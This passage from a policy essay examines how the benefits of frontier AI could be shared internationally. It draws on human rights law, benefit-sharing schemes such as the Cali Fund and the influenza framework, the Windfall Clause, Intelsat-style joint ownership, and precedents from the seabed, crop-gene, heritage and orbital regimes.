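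General Comment 25 calls on states to require private companies, especially big technology companies, to carry out human rights due diligence. France made such checks compulsory by law in 2017, but only for companies with at least 5,000 employees.

### A health ministry that wants a frontier model

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants nurses in rural clinics to consult a frontier model during 20 million appointments a year. The developer charges 10 cents per consultation and spends 4 cents of that on computing (all figures are invented). The ministry would pay \$2 million a year, of which \$800,000 would cover the computing and \$1.2 million the developer's other costs and profit.

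The ministry's patients, not the ministry itself, hold the human right to share in the benefits of science. As a party to the Covenant, Malawi must give them access to applications of science that are critical to their health, as far as its resources allow, and must seek help if it cannot pay. Before asking for that help, it would need evidence that the model improves treatment, ideally from a trial in its own clinics. If a free open-weight model worked as well, Article 15 would give the ministry little ground for demanding the newest one.

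| Whom could Malawi approach? | What could it ask for? | On what basis? | Could it enforce the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, if the developer is Mistral | Rules that keep the price affordable, and aid | Articles 2 and 15 | Hardly |
| The United Kingdom, if the developer is Google DeepMind | The same, though the parent company is American | Articles 2 and 15 | Hardly |
| China, if the developer is Alibaba | Computing power and training, since many of the weights are free | Articles 2 and 15 | Hardly |
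| The United States, if the developer is OpenAI | Voluntary help | The Universal Declaration | No |
| The developer | A lower price | Its own promises; the Guiding Principles do not require one | Only if a contract provides for it |

The developer's margin and the computing cost raise different legal issues. France could reduce the \$1.2 million margin by regulating Mistral's prices in poor countries or by making low prices there a condition of public funding. Regulation cannot remove the \$800,000 computing cost, because someone has to pay for chips and electricity. If Malawi asked other states to cover that cost, it would be asking for aid, which rich states say they do not legally owe.

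Malawi would also struggle to find a court to hear its case. The United Kingdom accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice but excludes disputes with Commonwealth members such as Malawi. France lets individuals complain to the committee, but a patient in Malawi would first have to show that she was under French jurisdiction.

The ministry would do better to use the right as an argument in negotiations. It could apply to the World Bank for a grant and remind the parties to the Covenant that their human rights obligations apply when they vote at the Bank. It could also ask the committee to question France about Mistral's prices at France's next periodic review.

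### What the right could require for each asset

| Asset | Who holds title? | Who may use it? | What duties follow? | Who receives a share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, as before | The developer and those it admits, with affordable services where basic rights depend on them | States must work towards affordable access and regulate the companies they control | Everyone, with priority for disadvantaged people |
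| Training compute | The owner, as before | The owner, its tenants and researchers whom states support | States must fund research infrastructure, and rich ones should help poorer ones build it | Researchers and public institutions |
| Safety knowledge | The holder while it is secret; nobody once it is published, apart from copyright in the text | Everyone, apart from material that states may lawfully restrict | States must make information on risks accessible and protect the freedom to publish | Everyone |

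The right usually supports a claim to use AI services and seldom a claim to copies of the weights, since people like Malawi's nurses need only the model's answers. The case for publishing weights is stronger when the public paid for the training, because the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights thinks that research findings and data funded by states should be open to the public. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus on a public supercomputer and released its weights in 2025.

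The case for openness is strongest for safety knowledge. The committee considers secrecy contrary in principle to the integrity of science, and it wants governments to publish the risks of controversial technologies so that people can decide whether to accept them. Scientists also have a right in principle to publish their results, and states should ensure that contracts restrict this right only in ways that are reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest. If a London laboratory's contract barred an employee from publishing a method for detecting sabotage by AI models, she could argue that the British government should not let the laboratory enforce that clause.

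## Paying for access: benefit-sharing contracts and jointly owned enterprises

A health ministry in Malawi could enforce a lower price for a frontier model only if a contract entitled it to one. Some international schemes are built on this kind of bargain, in which a company or state accepts a duty in return for something it needs, such as a virus sample, entry to a market or a share in a joint venture.

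Paying developers to accept obligations avoids some of the problems with the common heritage and human rights approaches. Companies cannot join treaties, but an international organisation can sign a contract directly with a developer such as OpenAI. The developer keeps its property and agrees to each duty, so it has no claim for expropriation.

The price depends on what the developer could do instead. If access to something is worth $v$ to a developer and the cheapest substitute costs $a$, the duties it will accept in exchange can cost it at most

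$$\min(v,\;a).$$

The holder of a virus sample that a company cannot get elsewhere can therefore obtain a lot in return for access, but almost nothing for data that anyone can download, because $a$ is close to zero in that case.

### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Influenza vaccine makers need samples of circulating strains, and a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO) collects them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending the network its samples of H5N1 bird flu because an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia expected it could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The framework is soft law, but the contracts that companies sign under it are binding.

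A body outside the network triggers the contract when it receives the network's biological materials. WHO's *Influenza* describes it as an advance supply contract between WHO and that body. A vaccine maker chooses at least two of six commitments, such as donating 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, reserving 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. In place of the 10%, WHO can accept any share between 5% and 20%.

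Companies that use the network must also make a yearly payment under section 6.14.3 of the framework, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework Partnership Contribution High-level Implementation Plan III*. Their combined payments must cover half of the network's running costs, or about \$28 million a year.

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that \$350 million has been collected so far. WHO has signed more than 100 supply contracts, which secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production and 250,000 diagnostic kits. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, Huvos (2026) calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health.

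The payments are real, but nobody has tested the supply contracts, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. A government with an epidemic at home might stop a manufacturer from exporting the reserved doses, as several did with COVID-19 vaccines. A contract with an AI developer would have the same weakness. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a supply contract with Kenya would not have kept them available there.

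A company that reconstructs a virus from a published genetic sequence may also never have to sign a benefit-sharing contract, because the duty to sign arises when a company receives a sample.

### The Cali Fund and data that are already public

The Cali Fund tries to close that gap for the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes, which researchers put in free online databases. The 196 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) agreed its terms in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, and it opened in February 2025. CBD's *Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value* (2026), a guide for companies, explains who should pay:

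- The company works in a sector that probably benefits from sequence data, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant breeding or biotechnology.
- It is large, which means that it meets two of three tests, averaged over three years: assets of at least \$20 million, sales of at least \$50 million and profit of at least \$5 million.
- It pays either 1% of its annual profit or 0.1% of its annual revenue, whichever it prefers.

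In return, the company gets a certificate stating that it is not expected to share more money under the scheme that year. At least half of the fund is for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

The list of sectors also includes information and technical services related to sequence data, "including those using artificial intelligence". A company that sells a model for designing proteins clearly belongs in this sector. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify, because biologists use their models but most of their customers are not biologists. The guide applies the rate to annual revenue without limiting it to revenue from biology, so a general-purpose developer would owe either 0.1% of its total annual revenue or nothing, depending on whether it counts as part of this sector.

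The first payment came from an AI company, the British start-up TierraViva AI (2025), which told the convention's secretariat that it was below the size threshold but was contributing \$1,000 anyway. That was the only contribution the fund received by the end of 2025, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). After \$7 in interest and a \$10 fee, the fund held \$997. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* reports that Ginkgo Bioworks, a larger American company, had pledged first but had not yet paid when TierraViva did.

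By 10 November 2026 the fund had received \$10,588, all from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments*. The article cites estimates that the suggested rates could raise between \$929 million and \$3.65 billion a year from 21,690 companies. Receipts so far are about 0.001% of the lower figure.

Companies give several reasons for not paying. The scheme is voluntary, and The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* quotes a policy adviser at a conservation group who knew of no country that had passed or was discussing a law to encourage payment. A company that pays is therefore at a disadvantage to rivals that do not. Companies also worry that national authorities will ignore the certificate and charge them again. According to El Espectador's *COP17*, Astrid Schomaker, the convention's executive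 secretary, called the receipts disappointing but unsurprising for a new instrument.

These explanations are all plausible, but the main problem is that companies already have the sequences. The databases would stay open to a company that never paid, so paying would get it only the certificate. Governments could make the certificate valuable by requiring companies to have it before they sell a medicine, for example. At their October 2026 summit in Armenia, governments reaffirmed the recommended rates but left several operating rules for the next summit, in 2028 (Miljö & Utveckling, *Cop17*).

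AI training data are in much the same position, since developers have already copied most of the public web. The Cali Fund's formula would still suit them well. Only 16% of the sequences in the main databases record a country of origin, as Asianet Newsable notes, and the fund avoids tracing each one by charging a flat percentage. A levy on AI developers could likewise be charged without working out which text contributed to which answer. Developers would still need a better reason to pay, and avoiding lawsuits might be one. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay \$1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. A licence that protected developers from such claims would be worth much more to them than a certificate of good conduct.

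### Two treaties with unfinished payment rules

The agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, usually called the High Seas Treaty, took effect on 17 January 2026. It covers genetic material from the open ocean and the deep seabed, and the sequence data that researchers derive from it. Researchers must notify a central clearing house before and after collecting samples. Governments must later report information such as where to find the resulting patents.

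The treaty does not yet require companies to pay. The parties can later choose among several methods, including a percentage of sales. Until then, each developed state pays into a special fund half as much as it contributes to the treaty's budget. A state that owed \$1 million for the budget would owe the fund another \$500,000. Nobody owes anything until the parties adopt a budget at their first conference, which the treaty requires them to hold by January 2027.

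This interim rule has an advantage for AI, because a government would pay a predictable sum out of taxes and nobody would have to inspect a developer's accounts. But it would apply only to states that join, and the United States has signed the High Seas Treaty without ratifying it.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, extends the influenza model to other pathogens.

Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), a participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the contract would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests the company is producing. The company would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices, with some flexibility. If it made 500 million doses, WHO would aim for 100 million and get at least 50 million free.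 The system must also include annual payments, at a rate that governments have yet to agree.

None of this is in operation yet, because governments left the details to an annex and cannot open the agreement for signature until they finish it. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* describes the deadlock in May 2026. Developed countries wanted rapid access to pathogen data, in some versions anonymous access, and opposed requiring every user to sign an enforceable contract. Developing countries replied that they would give up their data with no guarantee of vaccines. Developing countries have the better argument on anonymity, since WHO cannot hold an unknown user to a contract.

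Developing countries were still pressing for binding contracts when talks resumed in September (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). In November, governments said they aimed to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The BBC reported in 2025 that the United States would not be bound in any case, because it was leaving WHO (*WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*).

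| Scheme | What triggers the duty? | What is the rate? | Receipts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza framework | Receiving virus samples, or using WHO's network | Usually about 10% of pandemic production per commitment; about \$28 million a year from the whole industry | \$350 million, and contracts for about 11% of future vaccine production |
| Cali Fund | Commercial benefit from public sequence data | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, voluntarily | \$10,588 |
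| High Seas Treaty | For developed states, membership; for companies, no payment rule yet | Half of the state's contribution to the treaty budget | No company payments due |
| Pandemic Agreement | A pandemic emergency, for manufacturers with contracts | A target of 20% of production, at least 10% as a gift; annual payments still open | None, as the system does not yet operate |

The Pandemic Agreement's approach of reserving a percentage of production would adapt quite well to AI. Suppose attackers were using a new model to break into hospitals around the world. Under a similar contract, a developer would reserve 20% of its computing capacity for governments and hospitals that needed a strong model to find and repair security flaws in their own systems, and it would provide half of that capacity for free. The developer would keep the weights, and the duty would last only as long as the emergency.

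### What would a frontier developer pay?

Anthropic put its revenue run rate at \$47 billion in May 2026. (A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.) If the company counted as a user of sequence data and kept up that rate for a year, the Cali Fund's revenue option would come to

$$0.001 \times \$47\ \text{billion} = \$47\ \text{million}.$$

That would pay for more than twenty services like the hypothetical Malawian one, which cost \$2 million a year. It is also about 3% of what Anthropic agreed to pay the authors.

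Anthropic could choose the profit option instead, which costs less whenever profit is below 10% of revenue. With a profit of \$2 billion it would owe \$20 million, and with a loss it would owe nothing. To get a steady income from fast-growing companies, a fund would have to remove that choice, because such companies often spend everything they earn on the next model.

Payments under the Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, would come much later. A developer would promise, while it was still an ordinary company, to give away part of any profit so large that only a transformative advance in AI could explain it. The usual threshold is an annual profit equal to 1% of world output, or about \$1.2 trillion with output at roughly \$120 trillion. Anthropic would owe nothing even if the whole \$47 billion were profit, since that is about 4%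 of the threshold.

Above the threshold the clause could raise far more than the levy. If $R$ is revenue, $P$ is profit, $Y$ is world output and $\tau$ is the share the developer has promised, the two yearly payments are

$$L = 0.001R, \qquad W = \tau \max(0,\; P - 0.01Y).$$

If a developer with \$3 trillion in revenue and \$1.5 trillion in profit has promised 20% of the excess, the levy would raise \$3 billion and the clause \$60 billion.

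A company risks little by making such a promise, because most developers will never reach the threshold. The promise could also win it goodwill with governments and staff. But a company that did reach the threshold would owe $60 billion a year, and it could afford lawyers to help it avoid paying. It could move profits to a sister company or lower them by spending more. OpenAI's history is discouraging. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A Windfall Clause would need a named beneficiary with the right to sue, and preferably an early levy as well, so that some money arrives before profits reach the threshold.

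### Intelsat

Joint ownership can give outsiders both money and a say in what the developer builds, while a levy or benefit-sharing clause gives them only money. The standard example of joint ownership is Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites.

In 1964 the United States had the rockets and most of the technology for satellite calls, but each call needed a ground station at both ends. Other countries controlled the ground stations and telephone networks on their own territory, so the United States needed their cooperation. A small group of mostly Western governments signed an interim agreement, and each named a telephone company or agency to invest. The American investor, Comsat, started with a share of about 61%.

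Each member's votes depended on its investment, so Comsat could block any important decision. It could not approve one alone, because the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by 12.5 percentage points. The permanent agreements that replaced the interim ones in 1973 tied each investor's share to how much it used the satellites and capped any member's vote on the board at 40%. As other countries made more calls, the American share fell.

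Countries that had not invested could still buy capacity and paid the same as members for the same service. Members gained a vote and a return on their capital.

Intelsat stayed in public hands for 37 years. By the 1990s it had private competitors, and in 2000 the US Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict its access to the American market unless it privatised. In 2001 it transferred its satellites to a company in Bermuda, and the members received shares. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that the company kept serving poor and remote countries. The founders' rules thus gave way once the United States, the most powerful member, preferred a private market and could restrict Intelsat's access to American customers.

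### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this model in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the Oxford research group Forethought. He proposes that several governments build AGI together and ban frontier training outside the project. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

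There would be nine or so founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would not be a founder, in order to make Chinese membership more likely. The equity would go to four groups:

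| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other founding members together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, without payment | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

The United States could decide most questions by itself. A major decision, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

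The second condition is the more important one. Only countries would vote, so if companies bought the whole 23% and votes simply followed the remaining equity, the American share of the votes would be

$$\frac{52}{100-23} \approx 67.5\%,$$

which is just over two-thirds. The note intends the United States to have 52% of the votes, so the treaty would have to fix that figure. Otherwise only the founders' separate consent would restrain it.

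Two physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would be able to shut all of them down. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. Intelsat did not need such safeguards, because a member that seized a satellite could not have used it to take over the world.

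A country outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would be in good standing. It would get cheap but restricted access, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the reserved 10%. Half of that reserve is split equally among countries and half by population. Malawi, with about 22 million people, would receive roughly 0.04% of the equity. If the project paid out \$1 trillion a year, Malawi would get about \$400 million, or \$18 a person. Bostrom's open investment model offers people without savings much less. But Malawi's share would bring it no influence, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board.

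MacAskill calls the membership unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI. He also sees a risk that one central project would concentrate power and move slowly. The draft treaty would be temporary, like the Intelsat agreement of 1964, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Renegotiating the terms could help poorer countries if they had gained bargaining power by then. However, Intelsat's members renegotiated while the United States still needed their telephone networks, whereas the largest owner of a project that has AGI may need very little from anyone.

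### What can other countries offer a laboratory?

Chip supply gives other countries their strongest leverage over the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on German optics. South Korea makes much of the memory. MacAskill suggests that such countries form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States, with the implied threat of withholding equipment or selling it to China. He thinks the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions and so has little to lose by agreeing. But that control limits what the others would gain. The threat would also be risky for them, since ASML's machines contain American parts and most of these countries rely on the United States for their defence. Countries like Malawi would benefit from this leverage only if the suppliers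 bargained on their behalf.

Markets are more widely spread. Most of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States, and a government can make a contribution a condition of doing business. Canada tried something similar with a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies. It withdrew the tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A larger bloc could resist such pressure for longer. The European Union might manage alone, but African countries would probably have to act together, because a developer would lose little revenue by leaving a market as small as Malawi.

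Data holders can negotiate benefits in return for access if they have not yet released the data. In 2016 Moorfields Eye Hospital in London agreed to let DeepMind use about a million anonymised eye scans for research. In return, its clinicians would be able to use any resulting system that passed clinical trials free of charge for an initial five years. A health ministry with good records could ask for similar terms, perhaps for a longer period, but it would have to do so before handing over the records. Countries that have already published their archives online to be helpful no longer have this bargaining power over that text.

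Countries with spare electricity and land can offer sites for data centres. In return, a government could require a developer to reserve 5% of a cluster's hours for local universities. But many countries offer tax breaks to attract data centres, and if Kenya asks for 5%, a neighbour can ask for 2%. Governments in a region could avoid this undercutting by agreeing on a common minimum.

Governments can also attach duties to public money. Article 9 of the Pandemic Agreement would have governments adopt policies on attaching access conditions to the research they fund, such as affordable prices or licences for manufacturers in developing countries. A government that pays for a developer's computing time, or buys its services for the civil service, can write the same conditions into the contract. This is probably the easiest step for most countries because it doesn't require a treaty or another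 country's agreement.

A country's promise not to build frontier models is valuable only if that country could build them. France or China could demand a lot in return for such a promise. A laboratory would gain almost nothing from Malawi's, so under MacAskill's plan Malawi would get its shares mainly because the founders chose to be generous or wanted the project to look legitimate.

### What the schemes would require for each asset

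| Asset | Who holds title? | Who may use it? | What duties follow? | Who receives a share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer under a contract; the joint enterprise if there is one | The developer and its customers, or the enterprise's members and those it admits | The developer must pay or reserve access as agreed; members must stop frontier training elsewhere | The other party to the contract, or shareholders and countries in good standing |
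| Training compute | The owner, or the joint enterprise | The owner and its tenants, plus those for whom a contract reserves hours | The owner must deliver the reserved hours; members must contribute capital | Host countries, investors and users with reserved hours |
| Safety knowledge | The holder, apart from what a contract transfers | The parties to the contract, unless they agree to publish | The developer must deliver the reports and tests it has promised | The parties, or everyone if they publish |

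Contracts work best for compute, because the parties can count the hours of computing time the owner delivers. They work worst for safety knowledge, because a country that pays for a laboratory's test results may want to keep them from countries that did not pay, even though sharing them makes everyone safer. Public buyers can avoid this by paying the laboratory to publish the results.

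## Can private assets be placed under a shared regime?

Benefit-sharing contracts bind only the developers who sign them. Many advocates of common heritage want a regime that would also bind developers who refuse and cover property they already hold. Defenders of private ownership doubt that governments can do this without confiscation. Governments have tried something similar with seabed mining technology, crop genes, heritage sites and satellite orbits, and the results have varied widely.

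### The seabed duty to transfer technology

The sites that the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea reserved for the Enterprise, the International Seabed Authority's mining company, were useless without mining technology, which a few private companies controlled. Article 5 of Annex III therefore obliged mining contractors to share theirs. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) reprints the article in a note, marked as no longer applying. It was to work like this:

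1. Every mining contract would include a promise to license the contractor's technology to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions".
2. The Enterprise could invoke the promise only if it could not get equally good technology on the open market.
3. If another company owned the technology and did not generally sell it, the contractor had to obtain that owner's written promise to license it too. Without the promise, the contractor could not use the technology on the seabed.
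4. Either side could ask arbitrators whether an offer was fair. A contractor whose offer failed had 45 days to improve it, and one that broke its promise risked a fine or the loss of its contract.

"Technology" included manuals, designs, training and advice, so the duty covered the know-how that a patent licence leaves out. The duty would have ended ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

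The duty to transfer technology grew out of an American offer. Galindo (2026), in *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage*, recounts that Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, proposed letting private companies and the Enterprise mine side by side, and promised to support rules on technology transfer without specifying them. Developing countries filled in the details, and in 1978 Brazil proposed that developing states should also be able to claim the technology, which the United States saw as a dangerous precedent. Galindo counts compulsory transfer among the main reasons the United States voted against the Convention.

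The phrase "fair and reasonable" also worried companies. *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement* (Stoll 1995) distinguishes two readings. A licence might sell for \$50 million on the open market. If that is the fair price, the duty only protects the Enterprise against companies that refuse to deal with it. If the fair price is \$20 million because poorer countries deserve better terms, no outside seller will accept it, so the Enterprise can nearly always turn to its contractors, who lose \$30 million each time.

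Governments removed the duty to transfer technology before anyone had to perform it. Section 5 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) sets aside Article 5 and requires the Enterprise and developing states to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they still cannot get it, the Authority may ask contractors and their governments to help, consistently with "the effective protection of intellectual property rights". Stoll thinks the old text might have allowed compulsory licences or even expropriation by a contractor's government, whereas the new one excludes anything contrary to international standards on intellectual property.

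Other parts of the 1994 agreement reflect the bargaining power of the industrialised states. It could fully take effect only with the consent of at least seven states from a 1982 list of early investors in seabed mining, including five developed states. It also offered the United States, as the country with the largest economy, a seat on the Authority's Council, and let any three of the four members representing the biggest investors block a decision. Many industrialised states then joined the Convention, but the United States still has not.

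Bargaining power was only part of the reason for the change. Stoll notes that by then mining technology had become easier to buy and seabed mining looked less profitable, so developing countries were giving up less than they would have in 1982. Since commercial mining had not begun, nobody knows whether compulsory transfer would have worked.

Another technology clause in the same Convention, Article 62, survived. It lets a coastal state require foreign fleets to train its people and transfer fishing technology in return for access to its waters. Stoll cites a negotiator's account that developing countries most often pressed for such clauses where they controlled a resource and had something to offer. They controlled their coastal fish, but mining companies did not need their permission to withhold mining technology.

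### Crop genes and breeders' lines

Companies develop new crop varieties, like AI models, from material that many other people created. In 1983 the members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources, a non-binding agreement that described these resources as "a heritage of mankind" that "should be available without restriction". The definition covered wild plants and farmers' traditional varieties, but also breeders' lines, the unfinished plants that seed companies use to develop their next products.

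The United States and seven other industrialised countries recorded reservations. Their seed companies wanted free access to farmers' varieties but did not want to give competitors their own unfinished breeding lines. In 1989 the organisation's members agreed that intellectual property in new varieties was compatible with the Undertaking. This was a poor deal for developing countries, because their farmers' seed remained free while the companies' seed did not, and many of these countries came to prefer national control. In 1991 the members recognised each country's sovereignty over its plant genetic resources and let breeders decide whether to share unfinished lines. In 1992 the Convention on Biological Diversity, a binding treaty, recognised national sovereignty over genetic resources.

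Plant breeding depends on countries exchanging genetic material, because no country has all the genes its crops need. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001, therefore created a common pool for 64 crops and forage plants. The pool contains public-domain samples that governments control, the collections of international research centres, and whatever other holders choose to add. Companies do not have to contribute, and whoever is developing a new line decides who may have it during development.

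Anyone who takes a sample signs a standard contract. The recipient may not claim intellectual property that would stop others from getting the same sample in the form in which it came from the pool. If the recipient breeds a product from it, sells the product and restricts others from using it for research and breeding, the payment on sales of $S$ is

$$P = 0.011 \times (1-0.30) \times S = 0.0077\,S,$$

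or \$77,000 on sales of \$10 million. A company can instead choose to pay 0.5% of its sales of the whole crop for ten years. Payment is voluntary if others may breed freely from the product. Ordinary plant breeders' rights usually allow them to, so the compulsory payment falls mainly on patented products.

The pool has been much better at distributing seed than at collecting money. Breeders and researchers have received more than six million samples. No company made a payment based on its product sales until 2018, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, when a Dutch vegetable seed firm paid about \$119,000. At the standard rate, that implies sales of about \$15 million. Governments have supplied most of the money in the treaty's benefit-sharing fund. Some of the delay is because developing a variety can take a decade or more, but companies can also avoid payment by using their own collections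 or leaving their products open to other breeders.

Governments began reform talks in 2013. The talks broke down in 2019 over payment rates and the use of genetic sequence data, and resumed in 2022. Drafts for the November 2025 meeting in Lima proposed extending the pool to many more crops and adding a subscription, under which a company would pay a small percentage of its annual seed sales for access to the whole pool. A subscription would bring in money sooner and remove the need to trace genes from samples to products, but the fund would still depend on companies wanting what is in the pool.

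### Heritage sites that keep their owners

The World Heritage Convention of 1972 protects sites without changing who owns them. In Article 6, the parties recognise that sites of outstanding value are a world heritage and that all states have a duty to cooperate in protecting them. They do so while respecting the sovereignty of the state where a site lies and "without prejudice to property right provided by national legislation", so a cathedral can be world heritage and still belong to a church.

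The World Heritage Convention requires each host state to do all it can to protect its sites and forbids other parties from deliberately damaging them. A committee of states keeps the World Heritage List and a second list of sites in danger. The committee can add a site to the main list only with the host state's consent. Parties' regular contributions to a shared fund come to only a few million dollars a year, so host states and owners bear most of the cost.

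Even this modest regime met resistance. In the early 1990s a mining company planned a gold mine a few kilometres from Yellowstone National Park in the United States. The committee drew attention to the mine by putting the park on its danger list in 1995, but the US government stopped the project the following year by agreeing to give the company federal property worth \$65 million to abandon it. Some members of Congress saw the committee's involvement as a threat to American sovereignty and proposed requiring Congress to approve new listings. Their bill passed the House of Representatives but never became law.

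In Australia the Convention had more legal force. The state of Tasmania wanted to dam a river in a listed wilderness, and the federal government passed a law to prevent it. In 1983 the High Court upheld the central part of that law because the federal government had power to carry out its treaty obligations. The listing helped the federal government restrict what Tasmania did there, though it did not transfer any land.

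A country that fails to protect a World Heritage site can lose the listing. Germany lost one in 2009 after Dresden began building a bridge across a protected valley. Governments usually want to keep their listings because they bring prestige and tourists, but these benefits evidently did not persuade Dresden to give up the bridge.

### Orbital slots and radio frequencies

Satellites are private assets that depend on a shared resource. Most large communications satellites used to go into geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. Two satellites close together on the same frequencies interfere with each other, so the combination of position and frequency is rivalrous. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of outer space as territory. The constitution of the International Telecommunication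 Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use, describes frequencies and orbits as limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access.

In most frequency bands, orbital slots are allocated first come, first served. A company asks a government to file its plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). That government must then coordinate with countries whose earlier filings could be affected, and the company normally has seven years to bring the satellite into use. Entry in the ITU's register gives the company's satellite recognition and protection against interference from later ones, but it doesn't give the company ownership of the slot.

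Developing countries objected that the best geostationary positions would be taken before they could afford a satellite. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries went further and claimed sovereignty over the parts of the orbit above them. Other states rejected the claim as incompatible with the Outer Space Treaty, but the broader complaint succeeded. In 1988 an ITU conference completed a plan that reserved at least one position, with frequencies for national coverage, for every member state. The plan covers only certain bands, and the rest stayed open to whoever filed first.

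Both methods have drawbacks. A country can profit from filing early even if it has no satellite. Around 1990 Tonga, with about 100,000 people, filed for 16 slots, kept six after objections from other users and leased some of them to foreign operators. Reserving slots prevents a race to file, but a country that can't afford a satellite can do little with its slot.

The reserved slots have also become less important as companies have moved to lower orbits. SpaceX's Starlink network has thousands of satellites a few hundred kilometres up, where the 1988 plan reserves nothing. The ITU responded in 2019 with deadlines for large networks in certain bands. After the first seven years, an operator must have 10% of its planned satellites in place within two years, half within five and all within seven, or its rights shrink. These deadlines discourage speculative filings but favour companies that can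 launch quickly.

### Who had something to withhold?

| Case | What the shared regime covers now | What could each side withhold? | What happened to private title? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed technology | Requests for help, within intellectual property law | Companies held the technology and their states could stay out; developing states had votes | The 1982 duty left title in place but forced owners to license; the 1994 agreement ended that |
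| Crop genes | Mostly public samples, with a charge on some products | Countries could refuse new samples, but gene banks already held many | Companies keep their lines and most rights in new varieties |
| Heritage sites | Protection, with the host's consent | Hosts could refuse a listing; the committee could withdraw one | Unchanged |
| Orbits and frequencies | Positions and frequencies, but not satellites | Any country could cause interference or refuse a licence to sell services on its territory | Operators keep their satellites |

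Private owners kept title in all four cases, including under the 1982 seabed rules, so keeping title was not enough to make a regime acceptable. Owners and their governments resisted most when they had to give competitors the source of their advantage, which was unfinished breeding lines for seed companies and know-how for mining companies. They more readily accepted rules on where a satellite may transmit or what an owner may build near a park, because these rules restricted the use of an asset without giving it to anyone else.

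The orbital regime's advantage over the others is that even its most powerful members need it, whereas the United States had no comparable need for the Enterprise. A satellite company loses money if a neighbour's signal drowns out its own, so its government has reason to respect the register even though the ITU cannot fine anyone.

Four cases are a small sample, and other treaties fit the pattern less closely. Euratom, for example, owns the nuclear fuel that private power companies use and profit from, but governments agreed to this in 1957, when Europe's civilian nuclear industry was only beginning.

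### Figueroa's objection

The difficulty in these cases may lie deeper than treaty-makers' bargaining tactics. Figueroa (2025) argues in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* that the categories of international law leave out AI's political economy, meaning who holds economic power, who benefits from it and how law supports it. A handful of companies control the technology. National rules on contracts, trade secrets and corporate finance help them keep that control, while treaties mainly address states, many of which lack the staff and money to regulate companies richer than themselves. He gives the example of Kenyan workers who moderated content for OpenAI through an outside firm, an arrangement that makes their rights hard to enforce. *Law and the political economy of AI production* likewise warns against regulating AI without looking at how companies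 materially produce it.

The orbital slots support Figueroa best. Every ITU member has equal legal access to its reserved position, but many cannot afford to launch a satellite, so the equal right leaves most of the inequality in place. The crop treaty also gives him some support, since its drafters designed a payment that companies could lawfully avoid.

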